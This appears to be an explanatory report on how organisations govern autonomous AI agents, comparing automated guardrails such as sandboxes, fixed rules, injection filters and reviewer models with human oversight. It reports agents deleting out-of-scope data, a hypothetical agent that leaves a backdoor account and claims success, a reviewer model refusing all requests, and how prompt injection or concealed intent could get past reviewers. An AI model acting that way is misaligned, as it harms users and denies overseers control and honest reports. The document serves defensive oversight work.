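# Governing autonomous AI agents inside organisations: automated guardrails, human oversight and which catches more

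## What AI agents do at work and what there is to review

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. While a chat assistant produces text for a person to use as they see fit, an agent can search files, run commands, change records, send messages or make payments itself. Each of these actions is a tool call, in which the model generates the request and the surrounding software carries it out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses much the same definition but notes that there is no agreed one.

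Large companies are adopting agents fastest. In a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agents are used most for software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers. No other field accounts for more than a few percent. Most research on supervising agents therefore concerns coding agents, as do most of the examples below.

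### One request, several tool calls

An ordinary request to an AI agent is "clean up my old branches." Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a system that records every version of a project. A branch is a separate line of work within the project, and copies of it may be on the programmer's machine and on a server the team shares. Old branches pile up, and people are glad to hand over the chore of deleting them.

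The agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Here the model first proposes a command to list the branches with the date of the last change to each. The software runs the command and returns the output. The model then classifies, say, fourteen branches as old and proposes a command to delete them, which the software also runs. Finally, the model lists the branches again, finds the fourteen gone and reports that it has finished.

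The user specified very little of this. "Old" could mean untouched for a month or for a year. "My" could mean the branches the user created or all those in the user's project. The user also didn't say whether to include the shared server. The authorisation scope is the set of things the user or organisation has permitted the agent to act on. An action on anything else is out of scope, whatever the agent's motive. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply a strict version of this test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, where an action counts as authorised only if every target it names is in scope. If thirteen of the fourteen branches belong to the user and one to a colleague, the whole command is out of scope.

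Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, and varied how clearly each request stated the action, the target and the reach of the consequences. The agents could act without anyone's confirmation. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task needed. Most of the requests were vague by design, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use. But they do suggest that agents will often guess when their instructions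 leave gaps.

### Where the request could stop

One opportunity for review comes before the agent reads something, when a filter can inspect it. Besides the harmless-looking list of branches, an agent on this task might open the project's notes or a web page, where other people can write. Hiding instructions in such material to divert the agent from its user's task is called prompt injection. Anthropic's filter attaches a warning to suspicious content before the model sees it.

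The next opportunity comes before the agent acts. The software can hold the delete command and show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse that one action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's manual mode does this before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A separate model, called an automated reviewer, can also decide instead of the person, or a fixed rule can forbid all deletions on the shared server.

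The filter, the automated reviewer and the fixed rule are all guardrails, meaning automated mechanisms that limit, check or block what an agent reads or does. A prompt instruction such as "never touch the shared server" is not a guardrail. As Anthropic explains in its documentation, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

Finally, a person can review the finished work by comparing the project before and after, then restore anything that shouldn't have been changed or removed. This suits edits to files under version control, because the earlier version is kept. It also lets the reviewer see what actually happened. It doesn't help with actions that can't be undone.

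The number of actions that need a decision depends on what the organisation lets agents do without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a technically enforced boundary on the files, network and systems an agent can touch. The other 720 crossed that boundary, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval.

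### Reviewing an answer and reviewing an action

A person reviewing an AI's answer can spend an hour checking it against other sources and then discard it, and nothing happens in the meantime. Oversight of older predictive systems mostly worked this way, with someone judging a single output such as a risk score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's overseer instead faces a long series of intermediate actions, which arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The overseer is usually also the user, who is trying to get work done.

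Reviewing actions would be difficult even if the agent were slow, because the reviewer has to predict a command's effect before it runs, and the text of the command may be a poor guide. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's automated reviewer approved exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, replacing the code with a comment. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. A careful person reading the same commands could easily have approved both.

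Whether an action can be undone varies, even among branch deletions. When a programmer deletes a branch on their own machine, Git normally keeps a log from which they can rebuild it. Boot.dev's *Git reflog* gives 30 days as the default period for keeping such entries. The log stays on that machine, so it is little help to a colleague whose branch has been deleted from the shared server, unless someone still has a copy of the branch.

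An extreme example is the 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software car-rental businesses rely on. According to Ji and colleagues, an agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it deleted the live database and its volume-level backups.

Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appear to be rare. They made up an estimated 0.8% of Anthropic's sample of just under a million tool calls, which is still about 8,000 actions. The estimate is rough because Claude itself classified the actions and saw each tool call in isolation. The actions also vary widely in severity. A later analysis in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code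 scores 10.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

An agent may be overeager: it understands what the user wants but does more than the user would approve. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish. Another, whose name made it look like a leftover, was the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. Three of the agents deleted it. Qu and colleagues call this a problem of authorisation, not capability, since the agents did complete the task, and a test that checked only whether the rubbish had gone would have given them full marks.

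In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has a fact wrong. For example, it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

In prompt injection, the harmful instructions come from outside. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) imagines a third-party package with instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches the files is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach, though on screen this looks like routine setup.

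Finally, the agent may pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, it reported that it had not seen this in practice. A hypothetical example is an agent that is asked to remove unused accounts, leaves one in place as a way back into the system, and reports that the job is complete.

Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, which is reasonable, but a reviewer needs different information to recognise each one. Catching the cancelled job requires knowing who owns it, while catching the overeager deletion requires knowing what the user would have agreed to. An agent that conceals its purpose is harder still to catch. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their automated reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model may submit requests that look benign.

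### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can let through an action it should have stopped, or stop one it should have let through. Two fractions measure this:

- Miss rate = dangerous or out-of-scope actions allowed ÷ all dangerous or out-of-scope actions.
- False-block rate = permitted actions blocked ÷ all permitted actions.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 980 are permitted and 20 are out of scope. The same reviewer might perform as follows on a lenient setting and then on a strict one.

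| Setting | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Miss rate | Permitted actions blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 of 20 | 20% | 49 of 980 | 5% |
| Strict | 1 of 20 | 5% | 147 of 980 | 15% |

The strict setting stops three more bad actions but also blocks 98 more good ones. Because bad actions are rare, only 19 of its 166 blocks are correct, and a user who sees that record may well switch the reviewer off. Neither rate accounts for severity, so a lost scratch file and a lost database each count as one miss.

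Lowering the false-block rate tends to raise the miss rate, because good and bad actions often look alike. The command that deletes a user's own branch has the same form as the one that deletes a colleague's. A reviewer that cannot tell them apart has to apply the same threshold of suspicion to both. In Anthropic's own figures, a fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real overeager ones. A slower second check re-examined only the actions the filter had flagged, so it could release some of them but could not catch any that the filter had missed. With the second check added, the false-block rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%.

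Yang and colleagues found an extreme case of this. When they put a stronger model into Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second check, and the product treats a missing answer as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. A miss rate on its own therefore means very little, because a reviewer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Better information can lower both the miss rate and the rate of wrong blocks, as it did when Yang and colleagues wrote the authorisation scope into the request.

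### The claim in dispute

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. It argued that its reviewer had matched or beaten manual approval on every measure it tested and that agents could now work alone for longer, though it still advised people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI makes a similar case for Codex, and both companies would replace most human approvals with automated review. Mitchell and colleagues hold that human oversight of agents fails largely because developers and employers have given overseers so little support, and they would improve it with better interfaces, training and staff rotation. Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but doubts that it can stop an attack like the malicious package he describes.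 He would rather limit what agents can reach, following the security rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. An organisation can combine all three approaches, but their proponents disagree about which it should rely on most when it gives agents to more people and leaves them running for longer.

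## How automated guardrails check an agent's actions

Claude Code and Codex both put several guardrails between an agent and the systems it works on. A sandbox limits what a command can reach. Fixed rules decide the cases that someone anticipated, a filter screens what the agent reads, and an automated reviewer judges most of the remaining actions. If the reviewer refuses an action, further rules determine whether the agent tries something else or a person steps in. The order differs slightly between the two products. Codex applies the sandbox first, and only actions that need to leave it are checked further. Claude Code applies its fixed rules first, and the sandbox, if the user has turned it on, confines a command once it runs.

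### The sandbox

The operating system enforces a sandbox, so the limits hold whatever the model attempts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox typically confines the agent to its working folder, with network access off by default. An organisation can then loosen these limits selectively. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy for the company's own staff that lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks others such as the public text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

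Sandboxes are a good defence against plain mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access, without the sandbox or the automated reviewer (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would try to set up a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then delete the home folder by mistake. A sandbox that confined the model to a project folder should have stopped the deletion, because the home folder lies outside that folder.

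A sandbox restricts where an agent can act, regardless of why, but does little to protect what is inside the boundary. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in. In the tidying experiment by Qu and colleagues, the only copy of the passwords was in the folder the agents were tidying, so a sandbox around that folder would not have protected it. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intent could do harm inside the sandbox without their reviewer seeing it.

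### Fixed rules

A fixed rule matches the text of a command or the name of a tool and determines whether the action runs, is refused or needs a person's approval. No model is involved, so the same command always gets the same result. OpenAI's own rules, for example, let Codex list proposed code changes and read server logs without approval. In Claude Code, a rule that refuses an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks.

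Administrators can impose rules that individual users cannot loosen. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a company-wide command rule for Codex can forbid a command or require a prompt before it runs, but cannot allow a command. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. Codex can fetch these rules from OpenAI's servers, but if the fetch fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. An organisation that depends on the rules would be safer installing them on its machines too. By November 2026 Codex also had command rules that require fresh approval from a person, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

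Rules that allow actions cause more trouble, because people write them to avoid approval prompts and often make them too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so this permits almost anything. Claude Code suspends such broad rules while auto mode, its automated review, is on. Otherwise, Anthropic explains, the reviewer would never see the commands most capable of causing damage. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, stay in force. Even a narrow rule can let through a harmful variant that its author didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the reviewer, though this adds a short wait for each.

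Fixed rules are limited because they check only a command's wording. For instance, a rule can't stop an agent from deleting other people's branches while allowing other deletions, because the command doesn't show who owns a branch. A rule may also miss a command that does the same thing as a forbidden one but is written differently.

### Screening what the agent reads

After each action, the agent reads the result, such as a web page, a file or the output of a command, which may contain a prompt injection. In Claude Code, Anthropic runs a filter on these results. The filter leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. The model may not follow this warning.

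The filter matters because, as described below, the automated reviewer doesn't receive this material. Anthropic argues that the two layers compound, since an attack has to get past the filter, divert the agent, and then produce an action that the reviewer, which hasn't received the hidden instructions, rates as both safe and in line with the user's request.

The filter looks for attempts to take over the agent, so it is unlikely to catch information that is merely wrong. For example, an out-of-date note that lists a live database as a test copy contains no instructions and would look like any other note.

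### Which actions reach the reviewer

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any others that the remaining fixed rules allow. These run immediately. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review because a person can inspect and reverse them later through version control. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

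In the branch example from the previous section, the command that lists the branches runs immediately because it only reads data, but the command that deletes them goes to the reviewer.

The second tier has exceptions. Some project files control how the project's tools behave or what the agent may do, so a harmless-looking edit to one could change what runs later. Claude Code sends edits to these files to the reviewer even if a fixed rule allows them. It also asks the user the first time an agent tries to read a file outside its working folders.

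Sorting actions this way keeps the agent fast, but the reviewer never sees a bad edit to the project's ordinary code. Someone has to find such an edit afterwards, by reading the changes or running tests.

### Two stages of review

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model reads the conversation and the proposed action, then answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model generates. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately.

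If the first stage flags the action, the model gets the same material again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason in writing before it decides. This takes longer, but only a small share of actions need it, and the system can reuse most of its earlier computation because the two requests are identical up to the final instruction. As the figures in the previous section showed, the second stage releases some dangerous actions along with the harmless ones.

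The reviewer must determine what the action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. To determine what the action would do, its instructions require it to judge the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and to treat a chain of commands as a single action.

Authorisation is harder to judge. The reviewer starts from the user's request and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and the reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites the history of a branch on the shared server, so the user has to name the branch as well as tell the agent "you can force-push". The approval normally covers only that one action.

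Restrictions are much easier to state. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks every push until the user says otherwise, even if the agent concludes that the reason for waiting has passed. But the restriction exists only as a message in the conversation, which the reviewer rereads each time, and it can disappear when Claude Code condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

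The reviewer also tends to go wrong when judging consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly recognised the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

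The reviewer model has since changed. In March it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by November the default was Claude Sonnet 5, and users could choose another. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the review as part of the agent's own requests to the model, instead of Claude Code sending a separate request. Results for one reviewer model may not carry over to the next, given what happened when Yang and colleagues swapped in a stronger model.

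### What the reviewer is not shown

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and any standing instructions the user has written for the project. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool outputs.

The guardrail removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into allowing an action. An agent that has decided to delete something may well write that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target is certainly its own, and the reviewer may believe it. The guardrail also removes tool outputs, because hostile text can enter through them and the reviewer usually doesn't need them. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can still see that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the action.

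When Anthropic also included the agent's prose and the tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on the company's set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. The reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was shown only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel a job by a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't know whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Similarly, the list the agent read may have shown that a colleague made the last change to one of the fourteen branches, but the reviewer sees only a command with fourteen names in it. This matters because honest mistakes, one of the two problems Anthropic designed the reviewer to catch, often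 depend on such details.

Anthropic has since filled part of the gap by having its software supply certain facts directly. Claude Code checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the reviewer. Anthropic reported in August that the reviewer also gets information about whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. This is a sensible compromise because the facts come from Anthropic's own checks rather than from text a stranger may have written. However, each check covers only what it was built to check, and neither of these establishes who owns a branch. An organisation can add its own notes to the result of a tool call, and the reviewer treats those notes as coming from the application. The notes could, for instance, identify the owner of each job on a shared cluster.

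### Where an organisation writes its policy

A reviewer that knows nothing about a company can't tell the company's own storage from a stranger's. By default, auto mode trusts the folder the agent is working in and the servers already linked to that project, and treats everything else as external. Anthropic therefore gives organisations four lists to fill in, all in ordinary sentences:

- The environment list describes the organisation: which code repositories, storage and internal sites it trusts, where it keeps sensitive data, and who may receive that data.
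- Hard denials are actions the reviewer should block whatever the user says.
- Soft denials are actions it should block unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for that exact action.
- The allow list holds the exceptions to soft denials.

Anthropic has added the hard denials since the spring. The built-in one blocks sending data or secrets to outsiders, and a user who needs to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also added separate rules for where secrets and other confidential information may go. For example, before an agent can put a customer's email address into a bug report, the user must have named both the information and the recipient, even if the report is private.

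Other defaults have loosened. In March, auto mode blocked uploads straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone else builds on. By November it allowed them, though it still checked the content and separately scrutinised branches whose names suggested that an upload would publish something.

Because a model interprets these prose lists, they are weaker than they look. Developers can't delete the organisation's entries, but they can add their own, and a developer's exception can override an organisation's soft denial. Anthropic says the combined lists are not a hard policy boundary. For actions that must never happen, it directs administrators to fixed rules, which apply before the reviewer is consulted and which developers can't override. It is also easy to discard the built-in soft denials by mistake, because an organisation's own list replaces them all unless it includes a marker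 to keep them.

Auto mode ignores policy lists stored inside the project, because anyone who can change the project's files could otherwise write exceptions for the agent.

### When one agent hands work to another

On larger tasks an agent may start other agents, called subagents, and give each a part of the work. A reviewer that relies on the user's messages has trouble checking a subagent, because the main agent's instructions appear where the user's messages normally would, so every task looks fully authorised.

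Anthropic runs the reviewer when the main agent delegates a task to a subagent, while the reviewer can still compare the task with what the user asked for and refuse it. Each action the subagent then takes goes through the same rules and review as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its work and final report in case something the subagent read diverted it from the task. If this last check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. The subagent has already acted by then, so the check can only limit the consequences. Newer versions also review the messages that agents send each other while they work.

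### After a refusal

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it normally doesn't interrupt anyone. It gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach, not to work around the decision. Wrong blocks are tolerable because they usually lead to one more attempt rather than the failure of the whole task. Claude Code also blocks the action if the reviewer fails to return a usable verdict.

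After the reviewer refuses 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on it and asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. These thresholds are fixed.

An agent running unattended may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either threshold. By November, it skipped the blocked action and let the agent continue. That suits an overnight job that has been wrongly blocked a few times, but it removes the only automatic stop for an agent that keeps attempting something the reviewer won't allow. The reviewer must still refuse each attempt, and each further attempt gives it another chance to make a mistake.

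### Auto-review and the 10,000 actions

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that changes who answers an agent's requests for approval without changing what the agent may do. Codex still works inside its sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside, but a second Codex agent considers the request instead of a person. Trębacz and colleagues say one reason to use a separate agent is that training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so it is liable to treat approval as an obstacle.

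In the snapshot of 10,000 actions mentioned in the previous section, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. People were therefore interrupted 3 times instead of 720. OpenAI says interruptions generally fall by a factor of roughly 200.

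OpenAI says that the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. The snapshot measures interruptions, not safety. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals a careful person would have refused, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did damage. Miss rates come from separate tests, which a later section compares. The sandbox alone handled about 93% of the actions, so a badly drawn boundary would matter more than a modest change in the reviewer's accuracy. If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises redrawing the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

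The two companies' reviewers differ most in what they get to read.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reads and project edits, unless a fixed rule settles them | Requests to leave the sandbox, and calls to outside tools that need approval |
| The agent's prose | Removed | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning left out |
| Tool outputs | Removed, apart from facts supplied by trusted software | Relevant ones included |
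| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user; unattended runs continue | Ends the turn |

Auto-review's reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore see that a colleague made the last change to one of the fourteen branches, where auto mode's reviewer would have to guess. But it also reads the agent's own account of what it is doing and text that outsiders may have written. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers were sometimes able to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that the company does not expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. It isn't obvious which design is better. Anthropic's auto mode is probably safer where agents read a lot of material from strangers, and OpenAI's Auto-review where the main danger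 is acting on the wrong object.

When Auto-review refuses an action, the user can approve that one action for a single retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the approval attached, and the reviewer can refuse it again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, has probably changed too. In April it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly, and in August Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before.

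### The same layers in a refund

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, not just its coding tool. The layers apply fairly directly to other kinds of work. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer emails that she paid twice for a $60 order and wants one payment back. The agent looks up the order, proposes a refund and drafts a reply.

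An account with limited powers replaces the sandbox. The shop could give the agent an account that can refund past orders to the original card but can't pay anyone else. The worst outcome is then a refund that the customer wasn't owed. The account's restrictions limit the loss, but they don't check whether a refund is deserved.

Fixed rules are the next check. The shop might provide one tool for refunds of up to $100 and another for larger ones, and require a person to approve any use of the second. In Claude Code, when an organisation marks an outside tool as needing a person's approval and the setting reaches the session, the request skips the automated reviewer and goes straight to a person. In Codex, Auto-review can take over approvals for outside tools, so a shop that wants a person to decide would need to check that its settings send requests to one. The rule checks only the refund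 amount, not whether the customer really paid twice.

A filter should screen the customer's email, since anyone can write to a shop. If the email also told the agent to refund several other orders, the filter should attach a warning. The filter would find nothing to flag if the customer only lied about having paid twice.

The $60 refund then goes to the automated reviewer, along with the shop's written policy that agents may return duplicate payments. A reviewer like auto mode's would see the proposed refund and the policy, but not the payment record the agent had looked up, so it couldn't confirm that there were two payments. A reviewer like Auto-review's could compare the refund with the record, but it might also read the customer's email. It would probably be best for the shop's own software to count the payments and give the reviewer the total, much as Claude Code does with unsaved changes.

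If the reviewer refuses, the agent gets the reason and can ask the customer for a receipt or pass the case to a member of staff. If the reviewer wrongly approves a refund, the shop will find out only from its records. OpenAI keeps logs of what its staff asked Codex to do, which actions were approved and what the tools returned. When its security software raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent reads those logs and sends an analysis to the security team, who decide whether anything went wrong. A shop could review its refunds in the same way, but it would be trying to recover money it had already paid out.

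## How organisations arrange human oversight

Human oversight includes checks made after an agent has acted, such as a shop's weekly review of the refunds its agent has paid. People oversee agents in five main ways, and most organisations will need more than one.

| Form | What the person sees | When | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One command, message or payment | Before it runs | Everything it would do, since it hasn't happened |
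| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Before the work starts | Everything, though the agent may later depart from the plan |
| Watching live | Actions and results as they appear | During the work | Steps still to come, and earlier ones that are reversible |
| Reviewing finished work | The changed files or the draft | Before anyone relies on the result | Most file edits, but not sent messages or payments |
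| Auditing logs | Records of many runs | Hours to weeks later | Whatever backups or refunds can restore |

### Approving actions and plans

A permission prompt can stop an action before it does harm, but a yes-or-no choice is often too coarse. If an agent asks to delete fourteen code branches and one belongs to a colleague, the user wants to keep that one and delete the rest. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each tool call. Bedrock Agents, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets the user either confirm an action or take over to change its details. Both product examples come from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose survey for an international AI safety meeting in Singapore covers how developers and governments manage the risks of agents.

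Approving a plan takes less of the person's time. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and proposes its steps before it changes anything. For the branches, it might propose deleting those that the user created and that have not changed for 90 days, and only on the user's own machine. By approving this plan, the user would settle in one decision what "old" and "my" mean and whether to include the shared server.

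However, approving a plan doesn't make the agent follow it. If the agent later decides to tidy the shared server too, the user won't find out in time unless a fixed rule or an automated reviewer stops the command. The plan may also be wrong about who owns what, and the person approving it has no way to notice.

### Watching, reviewing and auditing

Someone who watches an agent live sees the results of its actions as well as its commands, and can step in when the work starts to go wrong. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, had a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Live supervision is reasonable for a five-minute task, but people are unlikely to watch a job that runs all night.

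For long jobs, OpenAI has built a monitor that follows the agent's work throughout and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. This saves the user a lot of attention, but it also means that a model determines when the user looks, so a problem the monitor misses may go unnoticed. The user also joins in the middle of the task and has to work out from the history what the agent was trying to do.

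Reviewing finished work lets the person judge the result at their own pace. But comparing the code before and after covers only the project's files, so it won't show that the agent also emailed a customer or changed a setting in another system. An organisation can review more work this way by having agents prepare drafts. For instance, the shop's agent could queue its replies for a member of staff to send.

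An audit can reveal a pattern that no single review would, though it comes too late to prevent the first mistake. If an agent gives forty unjustified $60 refunds to new accounts, each might look like an ordinary slip, but together they suggest that customers have learned what to write to get one. The auditor needs a record of what the agent read, which tools it called, what inputs it gave them and what they returned. Bengio and colleagues would also record the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. An auditor should treat that reasoning with caution, since research at Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

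### Which agents exist and who answers for them

An organisation can't oversee an agent it doesn't know exists. A useful inventory lists each agent, its purpose, the systems it can reach and the person responsible for it. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes keeping an inventory of AI systems.

Agents that nobody declares are the harder problem. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its report *Reimagine 2026*, and *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes what they said about approval. Some organisations still put a few days' work through a review process designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for permission, some teams stop asking. AWS sells AI services and gains from faster adoption, but it is plausible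 that a slow process can leave an organisation with less oversight than a quick one.

Each agent also needs an owner who decides what it is for and when to suspend it. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organisations should divide responsibility among decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity staff, and use contracts to set outside suppliers' duties, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. Dividing the work makes sense because few people can judge both a refund policy and a network setting. But each team may then assume that another is watching the agent, so one named person should have the power to stop it without consulting the rest.

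An agent often uses its user's login. The shared server would then record that the user deleted the branches, even if the agent did it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, argues that an agent should prove both what it is and whom it is acting for. If the agent has its own credentials, the organisation can also give it fewer powers than its user has, and withdraw them without locking the user out.

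An agent's credentials should expire. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent can keep running after the session in which someone authorised it, so organisations need a rule for whether its access lapses, passes to someone else or needs fresh approval. The main agent may create and discard subagents within moments, so subagents need credentials that last only as long as their task.

### Deciding who approves what

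An organisation with hundreds of agents can't work out controls for each one separately, so it sorts them into risk tiers, with set controls for each tier. At Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, Rafael Cavalcanti built a decision tree based on whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and its controls.

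That approach assigns whole projects to tiers, but one agent can take both trivial and serious actions, so individual actions should have tiers too. These should depend at least as much on how hard an action is to reverse as on its size. The shop might let an automated reviewer handle refunds of up to $100, have a member of staff review larger ones, and require a manager's approval before the agent changes a customer's bank details.

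AWS advises organisations to have people approve an agent's actions at first, to give it more freedom once it has a good record, and to be ready to take that freedom back. Its report compares this to a new employee's probation. But the supplier can replace the agent's model, and a good record with the old model may be a poor guide to how the new one will behave. An organisation that follows this advice should therefore require human approval again after a major update.

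Tiers are of little use if staff can switch them off. Besides the company-wide command rules described in the previous section, Codex's managed configuration lets administrators limit which approval and sandbox settings users can choose. Claude Code lets administrators disable the mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic has also extended the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, so that an organisation's login system can control which tools an agent can access for each user.

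Some companies run all their agents on a shared platform that logs their activity, controls their access and passes some decisions to people. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw this approach emerging when they interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations, according to MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails*. The platform lets business units build agents without inventing new controls each time, but it doesn't cover agents run outside it.

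### Logs and incident reports

A log is useful as evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Software outside the agent should write it, and the organisation should be able to detect later changes. Logs are also a security risk, as Google warns in its guidance on agents, because they collect customers' details and other sensitive material from every system the agent uses. Fewer people should be able to read the logs than can use the agent.

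Staff also need to know what to report and to whom. A rule that covers only actual damage would miss useful warnings. If an automated reviewer stops an agent from deleting a colleague's branch, the agent's owner should hear about it even though no damage was done, because the next attempt may get through. A report should lead to a change, such as a narrower credential or a new fixed rule.

### Stopping an agent

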